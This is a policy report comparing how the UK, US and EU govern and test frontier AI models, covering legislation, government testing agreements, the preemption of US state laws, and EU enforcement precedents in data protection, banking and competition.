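An earlier government response to MPs had accepted that Britain needed AI legislation. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes plans for binding rules on the developers of the most powerful models and a statutory basis for the institute. The statutory basis was meant to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so it would not clearly have given the institute the power to demand models. By November 2026 the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

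Pressure for a law grew in September, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses, and strong sanctions for organisations that damage human rights through AI. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said in its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that the rules should cover the whole supply chain. The report concentrates on discrimination, privacy and redress for people harmed by AI. A bill focused on those concerns could leave the institute's access to unreleased models unchanged.

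In November, the business committee listed ten gaps in the British framework, including no statutory powers for model access, no independent checks on companies' safety claims and no power to stop a deployment. It also wanted a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

The government's formal reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November. It had not appeared by 1 December, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which campaigners sent to the Prime Minister. The government had told the committee's inquiry, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that it had concentrated on building public expertise through the institute and that "static forms of regulation" might not suit the technology. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was still considering the full range of interventions.

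Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that by December ministers planned to seek international agreement before dedicated domestic legislation, using Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Burnham had told MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside the companies. On 5 December Metreweli called for independent testing before release to become an established requirement, as safety assessment is in aviation and medicine. The next day the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected legislation to require it.

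Reynolds argued that a British law could cut the country off from models developed abroad. A rule that bars untested models from sale does carry that risk, because a developer could leave Britain out of a launch. A narrower power to demand access, for use only when cooperation fails, would give companies less reason to stay away. The EU has held such a power since August. If developers keep releasing their best models there, Reynolds's warning will look weaker, although developers have more reason to stay in the EU because it is a much larger market.

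Supporters of a law disagree about who should hold the power. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn the institute into the regulator. A research group whose proposal appears in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. Turning the institute into a regulator would put the best testers and the legal powers in one body, but developers might then treat its testers as enforcers in every conversation. With two bodies, the institute could keep its informal relationships, and the regulator could step in when a developer refused to cooperate. The regulator would still need enough expertise to understand the institute's findings.

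### Other countries

Britain's arrangement resembles what Schwab and colleagues found elsewhere. They examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer at the frontier of AI. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

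The study is a working draft with data up to 30 July 2026, and a count of provisions cannot show how well they work. But the study suggests that governments find it easier to create a body that studies models than to impose duties on the foreign companies that build them.

Some countries have gone further in related areas. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science ministry investigate companies and order them to correct breaches of duties such as managing the risks of very large models and labelling AI-generated content.

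## US federal testing and the dispute over state AI laws

American federal agencies test AI models by agreement with developers. The binding rules for the most capable models, which Americans usually call frontier models, come from California, New York and Illinois. Congress has not passed a law, and the Trump administration and some members of Congress want federal rules to override the state ones. The outcome could decide whether a state may ever require a test before a model's release.

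### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works in much the same way as UK AISI. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

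Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also support work in classified environments, where testers could use questions whose answers are state secrets.

The Commerce Secretary has made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI, but its budget is small for that job. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a guide to a draft bill she co-wrote, puts CAISI's annual appropriation at $15 million. UK AISI, by comparison, has £80 million. If CAISI finds a dangerous ability, the developer decides what to change, because its agreements with developers are meant only to encourage voluntary improvements.

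### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The administration spent its first year removing rules on AI developers, but changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities in April. The legal researcher Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that senior officials who had dismissed security risks from AI began to discuss mandatory licences for frontier models, like those the Food and Drug Administration issues for medicines.

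President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, stopped well short of that. It gives the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

Section 3 gave these agencies 60 days to complete two tasks. The first was to develop a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The label depends only on hacking ability, so the process does not cover biological or other risks.

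A developer can calculate whether a model has passed the EU's computing threshold, but it cannot check a model against a classified US threshold. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that classification also gives the government some freedom to widen or narrow its review without public notice.

The agencies' second task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the order, it lets a developer:

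- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protection for confidential information and intellectual property
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that will receive the model early, mainly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure

The order counts the 30 days back from the date on which the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Press reports usually describe them as a period before public release. Since those partners receive a model before the public does, the government could see it earlier than the reports suggest. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply with the text.

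The order also says that nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what agencies can do under Section 3, and Section 5 leaves their existing legal powers untouched. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Fable 5, which Bullock called a de facto licensing regime.

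### A framework that companies could not photograph

The administration had finished the framework by 3 August, an official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day the White House presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that those present agreed to the arrangement. But the White House did not let them scan or photograph the document, and on 9 September Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the companies were essentially relying on memory.

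Outsiders know about the contents through people at these meetings. An earlier Axios *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the presentation, reported that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. One source told Axios that the government was in effect saying "you know when you're making a new frontier model".

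The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials from several offices would take part in the review. While it lasted, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. These measures would reduce the risks of internal use that METR described, but only during the review. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the public version. That makes the results more relevant to what the public will use, but leaves little time to retrain a model if the review finds something serious.

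The order made the benchmarks classified, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold is classified too. The framework itself is not classified, but the White House chose not to publish it. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called that decision "baffling".

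The government has good reason to keep a hacking benchmark secret, because developers could otherwise train on the questions and attackers could learn which abilities it fears most. The same reasoning seems harder to apply to the rules on who reviews a model and how a company submits one.

CBS News (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September. By then the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued four government offices under the Freedom of Information Act. It is seeking the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

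It is not publicly known how much the agencies have used the framework. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The better-documented reviews predate the framework. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6, and Google made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to officials before launch.

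The GPT-5.6 case also shows that a voluntary review can limit a model's release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that a limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model". Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says that government officials approved access customer by customer. Gao also quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who thinks a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

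Ji's description fits the events of June better than the order's wording does. A developer that declined a review would break no rule in the order, but it would know that the Commerce Department had restricted a rival's model at short notice. Officials could use the fear of a similar restriction to obtain early access that CAISI's agreements do not guarantee. The developer would have no published standard to appeal to if officials demanded too much.

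The White House added another voluntary measure at the end of September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that centres on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The phrase "morally binding" suggests that no court could enforce the commitment.

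### How federal law displaces state law

None of these measures overrides a state law. Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption, because the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes valid federal law superior when the two conflict. American courts recognise three forms of preemption.

In express preemption, Congress explicitly bars states by statute from regulating a particular subject, and courts then interpret the exact wording. In field preemption, Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it meant to leave the states no room, as they have with the radiation safety of nuclear power plants. Conflict preemption arises when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

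The administration has little basis for claiming field or conflict preemption of state AI laws. Congress has not passed a frontier-model law that could occupy the field, and a developer can easily publish a safety plan for California while also showing a model to the NSA.

A federal statute can also set either a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling on what they may require. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require employers to pay more. The Federal Meat Inspection Act is closer to a ceiling, because it bars states from adding their own requirements on how inspected slaughterhouses operate. If Congress set a floor for frontier models, California could still require developers to let state experts test them. A ceiling would prevent that, even if the federal law required no tests.

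An executive order cannot displace state law by itself. It directs federal agencies, and an agency can override a state rule only with powers Congress has given it. The order President Trump signed in December 2025 therefore pressured states by other means. According to Gao, it directed the Commerce Department to list excessively burdensome state AI laws and raised the possibility of using federal grants to make states abandon them. It also directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state laws in court.

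The order also sought a statute from Congress. In March 2026 the White House released the policy framework that the order had promised, setting out the "minimally burdensome" rules it wanted Congress to adopt in place of state ones. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) notes that two earlier attempts to pass preemption through Congress had failed.

### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all concern catastrophic risk. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, California defines this as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The law covers such harm from a few sources, including a model that helps with weapons or evades its developer's control.

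California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois followed California closely, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives the same revenue threshold for Illinois.

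| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report on each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serious incidents reported to the state | Yes, normally within 15 days | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes |
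| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| State may test the model | No | No | No |

None of the three is a testing regime. A large developer in California must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, which it could hardly do honestly without testing its models. But the law does not specify any tests or a pass mark, and it gives officials no right to examine a model. The developer must state in its report on a new model how far outside evaluators took part, but it does not have to use any.

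A company can therefore comply while revealing very little. Bullock cites xAI, whose framework describes its practices in cursory and general terms even though its founder, Elon Musk, often warns that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence. California has no realistic way to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors.

New York's law gives its Department of Financial Services some power to make further rules, which could in principle raise the standard, but Bullock doubts that a state financial agency could regulate Californian software companies with much rigour. New York's legislators initially passed an audit requirement. They removed it after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

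Illinois kept its audit requirement and, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), became the first state to require developers to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

An auditor in Illinois will compare a company's conduct with the company's own framework. If the framework promises a biology test before each release, the auditor can check whether the company ran the test and acted on the result as promised. If the framework promised only a weak test, a company that ran it would pass. The auditor might still ask to see test records that no public body has seen, so the audit could improve the evidence about a model without further testing.

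The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The law requires "demonstrated competence" and generally accepted auditing standards, but it does not give a state agency explicit authority to define them. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble, restrained only by the uncertain threat of lawsuits.

### When California accepts a federal rule

To avoid duplicate reports, SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. It does not have to require companies to send anything to California.

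A developer that wants to use the alternative must tell the office. After that, complying with the federal standard counts as complying with California's rules on incident reports, and violating it counts as violating the state law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer meets the conditions, so California still decides whether the standard is good enough.

The provision covers only incident reports. Even if federal reporting rules were fully equivalent, California would still require a developer to publish a framework and a report on each new model.

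A guidance document can qualify, so the federal government could use the provision without an act of Congress. The August framework looks like a poor candidate, though. Axios reported that it has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, and California probably could not designate a document it was unable to read.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026, two days after the executive order, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a federal AI law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They sought comment on the draft before introducing a bill. It is 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

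The draft would have turned the main duties in the three state laws into national ones. Large frontier developers would have had to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risk, report incidents and submit to outside audits. The federal Attorney General and the state attorneys general would have shared enforcement, so the states could still have enforced the law if the federal government lost interest.

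CAISI now exists at the Commerce Department's discretion. The draft would also have given it a basis in statute, $100 million a year and higher pay for technical experts. Bullock explains that the institute would have moved out of NIST and taken on a "quasi-regulatory" role, with power to make rules for auditors. It would have continued to test models, so it would have held both of the roles that British campaigners disagree about combining.

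Private companies called independent verification organisations would have done most of the compulsory checking. CAISI would license them, and every large frontier developer would have to hire at least one. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the organisations would assess a developer's handling of catastrophic risk twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked. They would send their reports to the director. They could also refer violations to the federal and state attorneys general, and would have to if a catastrophe seemed imminent.

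This goes further than Illinois, because the assessor would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate as well as whether it had followed its plan. Enforcement was the weak point. Bullock noted that CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an assessor or withholding records, but that a developer who hired one and provided the records properly might not have to act on the assessor's advice.

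In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. It would have preserved general laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer privacy, and laws on what happens at or after a model's deployment. The draft defined development to include evaluating a model before deployment to decide whether it met safety thresholds, so it would very probably have barred state laws that required pre-release tests.

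The audit and transparency duties would also have expired after three years. If Congress had not renewed them, the states would have regained their powers about when the duties ended, but would have needed time to pass new laws or revive old ones.

### The narrower July bill

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The act's *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) shows two large changes.

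The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the developer could challenge either. The American order would require only that finding, whereas the European Commission's interim measure also requires evidence that the provider has broken the AI Act. No federal body could restrict a frontier model on such grounds in any other way.

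The bill would also narrow the preemption. States could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk from frontier models. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause is meant to preempt. The summary does not list a state duty to submit a model for government testing, and a court would have to decide whether such a duty counted as "independent verification", which the clause does cover.

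A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would take over responsibility for the rules and license the verification organisations. Only developers that have revenues above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would need to hire one of these organisations. Smaller frontier developers above a lower threshold would have an Illinois-style annual audit.

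The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary may raise that figure but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

### The case for and against preemption

Supporters of preemption point to the number of state laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) counted nearly 1,200 AI bills introduced in the states and 150 enacted. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in testimony to Congress (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*) that companies across the country would have to follow the most aggressive state, so California and New York would set policy for Americans who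 cannot vote there.

The number of state laws matters less for frontier models. Most of the 150 laws concern other uses of AI, and the three laws on catastrophic risk are so similar that the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a de facto national framework emerging from the states. A developer can write one safety framework and use it in all three states. Thierer's objection still applies, because the other 47 states did not choose this common standard.

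Bullock makes a stronger case for federal law by arguing that serious regulation of frontier AI will have to come from the federal government, which has far more expertise than any state and is the only body that can handle complex national security work. Building that capacity takes years, so Congress should start before an emergency. This seems right for testing, because California has no equivalent of the NSA, and a state agency could not easily run a classified test or attract the few people who know how to design one.

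Competence is a reason to pass a federal law, but that law could still let states set stricter rules. Bullock supports the federal half of the June draft but judged the whole draft worse than nothing, because it would have stopped states from regulating the development of any AI model while replacing only their rules on catastrophic risk. Bullock would accept states giving up only the kinds of rules that Congress replaces. The July bill moved a long way towards that position.

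Some companies want the exchange too. OpenAI has proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the state laws as the national standard and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The plan would also strengthen CAISI. Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the state laws, and Gao reports that the company favours mandatory tests and giving the government power to block dangerous models. The Republican congressman Chip Roy also opposes preemption, calling it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

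The best argument against preemption is that it would make the country depend on whichever administration ran the federal regime. Bullock observed that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. An agency can neglect a law by writing weak rules or licensing lax auditors. Shared enforcement would only partly protect against this, because state attorneys general would be enforcing federal standards, however weak.

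States have also been a source of ideas. The federal transparency rules in the June draft copied parts of SB 53 almost word for word, and legislators in New York and Illinois had voted for audits before the draft appeared. If a state tried mandatory pre-release testing next, other governments could learn from it. A federal floor would allow such an experiment but create extra compliance work for developers, while a ceiling would prevent it.

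Preemption would do little to reduce testing in the short run, because none of the three laws requires any. It would directly end state control over disclosure and the Illinois audit, both of which the July bill would replace. The larger loss would come later, if federal oversight proved weak and the states could no longer respond.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless both houses pass it first. A Democratic majority could propose a stronger federal law with less preemption of state law, but President Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house.

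New York's law and the first parts of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January, two days before the current Congress ends.

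## How other EU regulators share cases with national authorities

Before the AI Act, the EU had divided work between EU bodies and national authorities in other fields. Data protection law gives each cross-border case to one lead national authority. Banking law puts the largest banks under a central supervisor and leaves the others to national ones. In competition law, the European Commission and the national authorities hold similar powers, and the Commission can take over a case. Each of these arrangements has been in use for at least eight years, so there is evidence of how well it works.

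### Data protection: one lead authority

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, could have exposed companies to a separate investigation of the same practice in every member state. Its "one-stop shop" avoids this by putting one authority in charge, normally the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. A disputed case goes through these steps:

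1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, such as those in countries where many affected users live.
2. The other authorities have four weeks to object, with reasons. If none does, the draft binds them all.
3. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond.
4. If it rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, which consists mainly of the national authorities. The Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months in complex cases. If it cannot, a simple majority is enough in the following two weeks.
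5. The lead authority has a month to adopt a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

The European Data Protection Board can change the outcome of a national authority's case. In 2023 the Irish data protection authority proposed to stop Meta's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States without fining the company. The Board ordered it to impose a fine, which came to €1.2 billion.

The GDPR sets time limits for objections and disputes but none for the investigation that leads to the first draft decision, so a slow lead authority can hold up a case for years. Until it shares the draft, the other authorities can do little beyond taking urgent, temporary measures on their own territory.

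A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, and any national authority can act against it. Italy did so in 2023 with an emergency order against ChatGPT, whose developer, OpenAI, had no EU establishment at the time.

### The Irish record

Most of the large American platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads the cases against them. It also answers Irish people's questions about security cameras and school records. According to the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and funding of €29 million. It received 16,160 new cases of all kinds that year, 45% more than in 2024.

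Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) received 315 valid cross-border complaints and concluded 208, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. The DPC also issued four final decisions in large inquiries. One fined TikTok €530 million for sending European users' data to China, after an investigation that began in September 2021. The other three concerned Irish public bodies: a government department, an education board and a university.

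Critics think this is far too little. Kai Zenner, who runs the office of a member of the European Parliament, and the analyst Maria Koomen collect the main complaints in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (2026). They cite the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who found that the DPC dismissed 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision and had never completed an inquiry into Google. They also object that Ireland appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of its data protection commissioners.

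By contrast, the DPC reports that it formally rejected or dismissed only 53 cases in 2025. The two counts probably measure different things. Schrems's figure seems to include complaints that ended without a formal ruling. The DPC settles many complaints by getting the company to do what the person asked, which it says can often be the best outcome for the individual. A settlement may satisfy someone who wanted a copy of their data, but it does not establish whether the company is treating millions of other users lawfully.

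In the regulator's defence, it has also issued €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, and companies increasingly challenge its cross-border inquiries in court. The other national authorities accepted its TikTok decision without a formal dispute. It also concluded 43% more cross-border complaints in 2025 than in 2024.

EU authorities opened 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures in 2025, and 572 led to final decisions, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. The Board did not have to settle any disputes with a binding decision that year. This may reflect good cooperation, but authorities may also have accepted weaker compromises to avoid long arguments.

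A new EU regulation, in force since 1 January 2026, tries to fix the delays. It harmonises procedures because differences between national rules had slowed joint cases, according to *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. It also sets the first deadlines for investigations, generally 12 to 15 months, with a possible one-year extension for the most complex cases. The deadlines apply only to cases that begin after 2 April 2027, according to *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* by the law firm Matheson. Zenner and Koomen doubt that deadlines will work unless missing one has consequences.

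### Banking: the largest firms go to the centre

The Single Supervisory Mechanism divides banks mainly by size. Since November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the significant banks in the euro area, and national authorities have supervised the rest. A bank generally counts as significant if it has more than €30 billion in assets, but a smaller one can qualify because of its importance to a national economy or its cross-border business. The ECB can also take over direct supervision of a smaller bank if it thinks this is necessary for consistency.

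Each significant bank has a joint supervisory team, led by an ECB official and made up of staff from the ECB and the national authorities of the countries where the bank operates. The team examines the bank's risks and proposes how much capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) it should hold. The proposal goes to a board that includes all the national supervisors, and then to the ECB's Governing Council, which can object. National officials therefore do much of the daily work on a bank, but no national authority can decide alone how strictly to treat it.

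Central supervision seems to have been stricter. *Supranational supervision* compared how much capital different banks had to hold for loans to the same firm, so riskier borrowers can't explain the differences it found. Banks under the ECB had to hold more than banks under local supervisors. Local supervisors had also given larger banks preferential treatment, which the ECB ended.

*Centralised or decentralised banking supervision?* also found that, among 746 European banks from 2011 to 2018, those under the ECB reduced their credit risk compared with those under national authorities. But the ECB took over the largest banks, and new capital rules arrived in the same years, so the change of supervisor may not explain all of the difference.

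Strictness also had drawbacks. *The Unintended Consequences of the Launch of the Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2017) found that the significant banks cut their lending more than other banks did around the launch. *The Single Supervisory Mechanism*, using data up to 2021, found slower but steadier loan growth at the banks under ECB supervision.

*Supranational supervision* also found two problems that joint teams did not prevent. The banks' risk models became somewhat less informative under the ECB, perhaps because local supervisors had known the banks and their borrowers better. Some particularly risky lending also moved to smaller banks, which national authorities still supervised. A size threshold can push risk to firms below it, so someone has to keep watching those firms.

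### Competition: shared powers and a central takeover

Until 2004 the European Commission handled most of the enforcement of EU competition law itself. Regulation 1/2003 then gave national authorities a full share in applying the bans on cartels and on the abuse of a dominant position. They and the Commission form the European Competition Network, which divides the work in four steps:

1. An authority that starts a formal investigation tells the Commission, and usually the rest of the network.
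2. The members decide who is best placed to act. One national authority normally takes a case that mainly affects its own market. The Commission is particularly well placed if a practice affects more than three countries.
3. An authority that finds a breach sends the Commission its planned decision at least 30 days before adopting it.
4. The Commission can open its own proceedings, which ends the national authorities' power to apply EU competition law to the case. If one of them is already working on it, the Commission must consult that authority first.

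Members can exchange confidential evidence and carry out inspections for one another. The Commission's power to take over cases is therefore mostly a backstop. A national authority can start without waiting for the Commission, which can step in if national decisions look likely to conflict.

A company can still face both EU and national cases over related conduct. In 2020 the Commission opened a case on how Amazon chose the offers it featured most prominently, but left out Italy, whose authority was already investigating related conduct. Italy fined Amazon more than €1.1 billion in 2021. The Commission closed its case in 2022 without a fine, in return for commitments from Amazon.

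The Commission evaluated the system in 2024, after a study that included more than 250 expert interviews. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, called the system "a resounding success", according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024), though she also wanted faster enforcement and better tools for digital markets. The Commission was judging a system it leads, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) also credits the network with applying the law consistently across the EU. The firm adds that digital platforms have exposed the network's limits.

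Central enforcement can also be slow. Google's appeal against the Commission's decision on its shopping service took more than seven years, and according to Zenner and Koomen, the conduct continued throughout.

The Commission is revising Regulation 1/2003. The Dutch competition authority wants national authorities and the Commission to set up joint investigative teams and adopt joint decisions, according to the law firm Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003*. This would bring competition law closer to the banking model, since one authority now usually handles the whole case.

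### Direct enforcement against the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online content, divides enforcement by the size of the service and lets the Commission take over some cases from national authorities. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU have extra duties, such as assessing the systemic risks of their services, and only the Commission can enforce these. National authorities supervise smaller services. They can also enforce the DSA's ordinary duties against a platform above the threshold if it is based in their country, unless the Commission has opened a case on the same breach.

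Christoph argues that the Digital Services Act is the closest precedent for the AI Office. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the act's extra duties taking effect in August 2023, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. It fined nobody in the first year. It issued its first decision finding a breach in December 2025, fining X €120 million. The case took two years, which is faster than the TikTok privacy case but longer than a leading AI model stays current.

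The DSA team also had advantages that the AI Office lacks. Christoph notes its larger staff and experience from competition cases. The largest platforms pay the Commission an annual supervision fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income, while the AI Act sets no such fee for developers of general-purpose models.

Consumer law may move the same way. The Commission can currently only coordinate national action, but in November 2026 it proposed to investigate large cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of turnover, Xinhua reported in *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to the proposal.

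### What an independent agency may decide

The DSA and the AI Act both give their central powers to the Commission, which also negotiates trade agreements and needs governments' support for its laws. Zenner and Koomen argue that this exposes enforcement to political pressure. They note that in 2025 the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta after American tariff threats. Some reformers therefore want an independent EU agency to take over enforcement.

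EU case law limits what such an agency could do. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, let two private-law bodies run a scheme that evened out the cost of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the charges it had to pay. In 1958 the Court of Justice ruled that an institution may hand over only "clearly defined executive powers", which it must supervise and which courts can review, and not discretion so wide that the other body makes economic policy. This rule, known as the Meroni doctrine, protects the balance of powers in the treaties, because an agency with broad discretion could make choices that the treaties assign to somebody else.

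The Court relaxed the doctrine in 2014. The EU had given its financial markets agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an emergency power to restrict short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back more cheaply. The United Kingdom, then a member state, asked the Court to annul the power. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (2014) recounts that the Court refused because detailed conditions limited ESMA's discretion and judges could check whether the agency had met them. For example, ESMA could act only against a threat to markets or financial stability, and its measures expired after three months unless it renewed them. The Court also gave weight to the technical expertise the task required.

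Later rulings made the position less clear. In 2017 an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, drew up a plan to sell the failing bank Banco Popular for one euro, and the Commission approved it within hours. Shareholders and creditors complained that the agency had really made the decision. A lower EU court tried to separate the agency's technical work from the Commission's discretionary choices, but on appeal the Court of Justice held that the two were "inextricably linked", so only the Commission's approval could be challenged in court. In *Eroding Meroni*, Simoncini (2025) reads this as a significant limit on an agency's ability to make its own decisions.

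A finding about an AI model's risk can also mix fact with judgement. An agency could clearly run a hacking test and report the score, but deciding whether the score makes the risk unacceptable, and whether the model's benefits justify leaving it on the market, is closer to policy. A legislator could write criteria for that decision, as it did for short selling, but there is no agreed score yet at which a model becomes too dangerous to sell.

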